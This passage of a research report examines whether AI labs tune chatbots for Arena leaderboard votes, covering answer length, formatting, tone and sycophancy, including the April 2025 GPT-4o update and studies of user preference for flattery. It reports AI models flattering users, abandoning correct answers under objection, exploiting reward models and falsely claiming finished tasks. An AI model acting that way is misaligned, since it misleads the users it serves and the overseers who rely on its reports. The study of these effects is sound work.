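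| Paying contractors for work aimed at a coding board | xAI | Reported by journalists |
| Training on battles and votes from Arena | Several large labs | Inferred from access and motive |
| Choosing checkpoints by predicted Arena score | Several large labs | Inferred from access and motive |

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the training of a family of small open models. The post-training data included the prompts, but not the answers, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, LMSYS's public dataset of a million conversations. A larger Google model wrote most of the answers. The team then trained the models against a reward model at least ten times their size, which it had oriented towards multi-turn conversation. The team does not name the source of the human preferences used to train the reward model.

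The same report puts Arena first among its tests of the finished models. Gemma 2 27B scored 1,218 points, against 1,206 for Llama 3 70B, and the team called this a new state of the art for open models. Google trained on prompts from the organisation that ran Arena and advertised its rank there, but this doesn't show that it was training for the rank, because real users' prompts are useful for any chatbot. The team also ran separate human tests of safety and instruction following. To reduce false statements, it added examples of hedging and refusing, although refusals tend to lose votes.

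The evidence about xAI comes closer to showing a stated aim, but it is second-hand. AI CERTs, a certification company, says Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors had worked on projects meant to raise Grok 3's position on a coding leaderboard. Scale AI's Outlier platform allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the tasks on WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages built by AI. Critics called this "hillclimbing" and warned that a model could become fitted to the test. LMArena's chief executive replied that using contractors to collect data is a normal part of developing a model.

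Arena scores also featured in model launches in 2025. Grok 3 had about 1,402 points at its launch, and Meta quoted an Arena score when it announced Llama 4. Publishing a score shows that a company values the ranking, but it doesn't show how the company trained the model.

Singh and colleagues think it likely that labs are using their Arena data to gain an advantage, given how much depends on the ranking. This inference is reasonable, since the largest labs receive the most data and the Cohere experiment suggests that it would help them. But the researchers had no access to other companies' training data, and the same facts would hold if a lab used its Arena prompts only for testing.

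### The case for training on preferences

Developers can answer that pleasing users is the purpose of post-training. A model trained only on general text can continue a document but is not much use as an assistant, and people's choices between answers are direct evidence of what a good assistant does. On this view, studying Arena's prompts and votes is market research. Frick and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. Blind voters preferred copies of Llama trained with four of the reward models to the original, although training with four others produced no detectable gain. The reward model that best predicted votes was also the best at identifying correct answers.

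The defence is strongest when voters resemble the model's future users and can judge what they are voting on. Arena's prompts are close to ideal for a lab building a general chatbot, but a lab building a tool for reading long contracts would learn little from a site that limited prompts to 12,000 characters.

Zhang and colleagues point out that even a genuine preference can cause trouble once a lab optimises for it. People who choose a 192-word answer over a 160-word one don't necessarily want 800 words. The votes cover only the range of answers that models gave at the time, so a reward model has to extrapolate beyond it. If it keeps giving higher scores for more of a preferred feature, such as length, training will push the model towards answers for which those scores are least reliable. New votes on the trained model would reveal the mistake if voters noticed it. They would notice an answer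 that is far too long, but might miss a confident false claim.

A lab can find out which kind of gain it has made by testing the model on data it wasn't trained on. New Arena votes can show whether the model has merely learned to exploit the reward model, because they come from real people. But only Arena's visitors cast them, so to find out whether the model has been fitted to those visitors, the lab needs votes from other people or tasks with answers it can check.

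In October 2026 Arena introduced an alignment leaderboard, which ranks models on behaviour that ordinary votes may miss, as described in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It measures whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Labs now have a reason to train for this ranking. A model could climb it by finishing more tasks or by admitting when it has failed, and either would be an improvement. But if the test misses some false claims, training against it could favour those that are hardest to detect.

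## Have released models changed? Length, tone and flattery since 2023

If labs train models to win votes, newer models should have more of the traits voters like. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) provides data to check this. It uses 241,768 battles from two Arena datasets, one covering June to August 2024 and the other April to July 2025. It measures the answers' stylistic traits and estimates from the votes how much users value each one.

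### What users value and what changed

Caoui measured length and formatting directly and had an AI model label each answer's tone. An answer counted as assertive if it gave confident directions ("You should do X") and tentative if it hedged ("This might help").

The demand model gives every answer a utility, which is the sum of its traits weighted by the user's tastes, the model's general ability and a random part. The user picks the answer with the higher utility, or votes "both are bad" if neither reaches a threshold. If a and b are the predictable parts for the two answers and the threshold is set at 0,

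chance that A wins = e^a / (1 + e^a + e^b)

Dividing this by the same expression for B gives odds of e^(a − b), so decisive votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike Arena's ranking, Caoui's model lets tastes vary across people and prompts. The main version leaves out ties and uses only English battles.

The table describes the average answer in each period and gives Caoui's estimates of each feature's effect, converted to Arena points, for a user with average tastes. For counted features, the effect is for an increase of one standard deviation. For the others, it is the effect of having the feature, with tone compared to a neutral answer.

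| Feature | 2024 | 2025 | Effect on votes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 | +121 |
| Bold passages | 6.2 | 18.0 | +18 |
| Headers | 0.7 | 3.4 | +6 |
| Bulleted items | 5.0 | 14.5 | +5 |
| Contains a table | 2% | 10% | +36 |
| Contains emoji | 2% | 15% | +16 |
| Positive tone | 12% | 18% | +9 |
| Assertive | 42% | 48% | −8 |
| Tentative | 16% | 14% | −37 |

Most of the changes were in the direction voters favour, although the effects of headers and bullets on votes are within the margin of error. Answers grew 77% longer. Bold passages also rose from 11 to 18 per 1,000 tokens, so longer answers alone don't explain the extra formatting.

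Assertiveness is the exception, because assertive answers became more common although voters slightly prefer neutral ones. Tentative answers, which voters dislike much more than assertive ones, became a little rarer. Together the two changes are worth about 0.3 points, so a lab trying to win votes would have had almost no reason to make them.

The value of the extra length is uncertain. The average answer grew by 432 tokens, or 0.36 standard deviations. That increase is worth 43 points in the version of Caoui's model used for the table, but only 5 in the simplest version, where all users have the same tastes. In the fuller version, tastes for length vary so much that about a quarter of users would prefer a shorter answer. Caoui acknowledges that the estimate also includes some of the value of completeness.

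The prompts also changed between the two periods. Requests for information or practical guidance rose from 43% to 60% of English prompts, and tables and bold type help most with these requests. LMArena also found more hard prompts in its 2025 data, though it had changed the classifier that labels them.

### Labs moved in different directions

Caoui's comparisons between individual models adjust for topic and date, so this problem affects them less. Models from xAI and Google gave the longest answers, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's were consistently shorter. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in 30% to 40% of their answers and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24%, but Anthropic's models rarely used them.

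Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were more upbeat than their predecessors, and those from OpenAI and Google were also more assertive. Anthropic's models barely changed on either measure. OpenAI's answers became easier to read and Anthropic's became harder. Caoui suggests this may reflect the customers each company wants.

Meta's trend partly reflects an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that the public never received. Caoui's data include this version, although Caoui describes them as covering only publicly available models. It gave the longest and most upbeat answers of any Meta model in the data.

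All these labs faced the same leaderboard, so the ranking alone can't explain why they diverged. By Caoui's estimates, Anthropic could have gained about 9 points by adding tables to a quarter of its answers. Anthropic either accepted a slightly lower rank or didn't value the extra points.

Style also contributed less than capability to models' growing popularity. Caoui estimates that the benefit users got from chatbots grew by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025, and that about 60% of the growth, or about 70% for coding, came from more capable models. Ten more points on a 100-point index of benchmark scores were worth about 59 Arena points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest estimated appeal, also scored well on those benchmarks. A high rank in 2025 therefore usually reflected ability as well as style.

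### Length on fixed questions

Giving old and new models the same prompts removes the effect of changes in what users ask. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* with 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as "Who wrote 1984?" They wrote the shortest adequate answer to each and counted how many extra characters 76 models produced, ignoring formatting symbols and hidden reasoning.

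GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, was the briefest, with a typical excess of 23 characters, compared with 51 for GPT-4 and 87 for GPT-5.2. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it answered only "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added the planet's diameter and other facts.

Across the 57 models with known release dates, however, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21. Release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in excess length, and with so few models, a correlation this weak could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). Some new models were very brief. On factual questions, GPT-5 typically wrote 8.5 extra characters, compared with 36 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

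Answers have lengthened much faster on harder questions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that average output length on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. Answers on Arena grew about 1.9-fold a year between Caoui's two periods. Nobody votes on benchmark answers, so much of the growth on Arena might have happened without votes.

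Reasoning training is one likely cause. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from the French company Mistral, describes an experiment in adding long worked-out reasoning to a chat model's training data. The more the team added, the better the model did on science and mathematics tests, but its chat answers filled up with inner monologue and backtracking, which the team considered undesirable in a chat model. Reasoning doesn't always lengthen the visible answer, though. In Borisov and colleagues' test, turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning mode raised its excess only from 87 to 90 characters.

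### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of approval changing a released model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, though it did not involve Arena. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement or praise sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

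OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen without any change in the signals themselves. Suppose the main signal takes off 0.2 for a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.3. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the total effect of flattery is

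0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.10

so training makes flattery rarer. At equal weights the total is +0.05, and training makes it more common. The sign changes when the thumbs signal reaches 40% of the weight.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests of behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

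In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a comment collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* that any use of thumbs-up data is risky.

The thumbs signal came from people using OpenAI's own product, so the episode is not evidence that a leaderboard made a model flatter users. It does show that users can approve of a model in a short trial even when it is bad for them. Arena battles are also short, usually one exchange, but voters see two answers, and a less flattering answer might expose the flattery in the other.

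OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. It had withdrawn a version that its trial users liked, which shows that labs do not always follow user approval.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Arena voters moderately favour agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used an AI model to grade answers from Arena and two other datasets on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. In Arena battles, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable the rest of the time. When the two differed, the more agreeable answer therefore won 59% of the time, equivalent to a rating lead of about 63 points. These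 figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers.

Agreeing is often right, so the researchers also sorted the claims by whether they were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer won than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared answers for a study of diverse values.

| User's claim | Arena | Community Alignment |
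|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This conclusion fits the three datasets combined better than it fits Arena, where the largest figure in the table, +23.4, is for invalid moral claims. Some of these groups may have little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points, but +23.4 would still be clearly above zero. On Arena, the preference was also stronger for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8 points).

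In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Each person was randomly assigned either a model that took their side or one that did not. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering model rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

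A second experiment, in which 804 people read about someone else's dispute, had similar results. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants. They also found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

However, people do not always prefer a more flattering chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference was only marginally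 significant.

The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with one that withheld approval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already flattering model with an even more flattering one. People may like some validation but tire of too much. If so, a lab that optimises for votes would increase flattery only up to a point.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found less harm. The ordinary chatbot gave more arguments for the user's side, but people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than when they decided alone. It also improved accuracy on questions with right answers. Only 10% of 249 experts had predicted convergence that large. The more sycophantic chatbot removed almost all of the convergence. A slanted answer can still give useful facts to someone choosing an investment,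 but it may contain little useful information for someone asking who was right in a quarrel.

### Has flattery increased?

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic, but since 2024 the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning has fallen by only an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year. The 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to +1.3, which rules out a large steady rise.

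Other measurements also show no steady rise in sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models, and the average rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that small models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with users much less than ChatGPT-3.5 had, mostly because they took neutral positions more often.

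Labs also differ widely in how often their models push back. In March 2026, Arena published results from BullshitBench, a test of whether models challenge questions built on nonsense. Among more than 80 models, the share of responses that clearly objected ranged from 2% to 91%.

Some sycophancy appears before any training on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, at stages from the end of general training to release. Even the versions with no post-training shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt. The habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from those versions but present in every version after post-training began. Post-training often starts with models imitating example answers, before any training on preferences, so this habit may also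 arise without votes.

### Rival explanations

Reasoning training and harder prompts explain the growth in answer length at least as well as votes do. Answers also got longer on benchmark questions, which nobody votes on, and the trend is weak on very simple questions.

Votes are a better explanation for formatting, since voters like tables and bold type and both became much more common. But labs can also pick up a style from each other. OpenAI says its post-training begins with ideal answers written by people or existing models. A lab that uses a rival's answers this way would copy their layout along with their content, even if it ignored Arena. None of these studies measures how much labs copied each other.

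User demand explains the warmer tone more directly than leaderboards do. After OpenAI released GPT-5, users still preferred GPT-4o's style, and the company brought the older model back, according to Caoui. OpenAI then described GPT-5.1 as "warmer by default and more conversational". The company would probably have made such changes without a leaderboard, because losing users matters more to it than the 9 points a positive tone adds on Arena.

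Complaints that a model has got worse are harder to interpret, because voters grew harsher even towards the unchanged models that Chen and colleagues studied. A company that responds to such complaints may change a model when only its users' expectations have changed.

Flattery can also come from the instructions given to AI judges during training and from information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges instead of human voters. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judges' instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played them down. In tests of 14 models, placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A chatbot with a memory feature could therefore become more flattering without any change to the underlying model.

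### Isolating the leaderboard's share

The most direct evidence would come from a lab training the same model twice, with and without Arena data, and comparing the two on prompts from its own product. Labs could also publish the answers of all the variants they tested privately. If the released variants usually gave longer and more flattering answers than the rejected ones, selection on Arena would be a likely cause.

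Outsiders could use a change in Arena's rules to test whether labs were chasing rank or following their own users. When style control became the default on the text board, apparently by late August 2025, length and formatting lost most of their value for ranking, but tone did not. Labs chasing rank should have stopped adding length and formatting while continuing to make their models warmer. Labs following their own users should have carried on as before. Caoui's data end in July 2025, just before the change, so researchers would need a third period. They could give the same prompts to dated models from before and after August 2025, allowing several months for new training to take effect.
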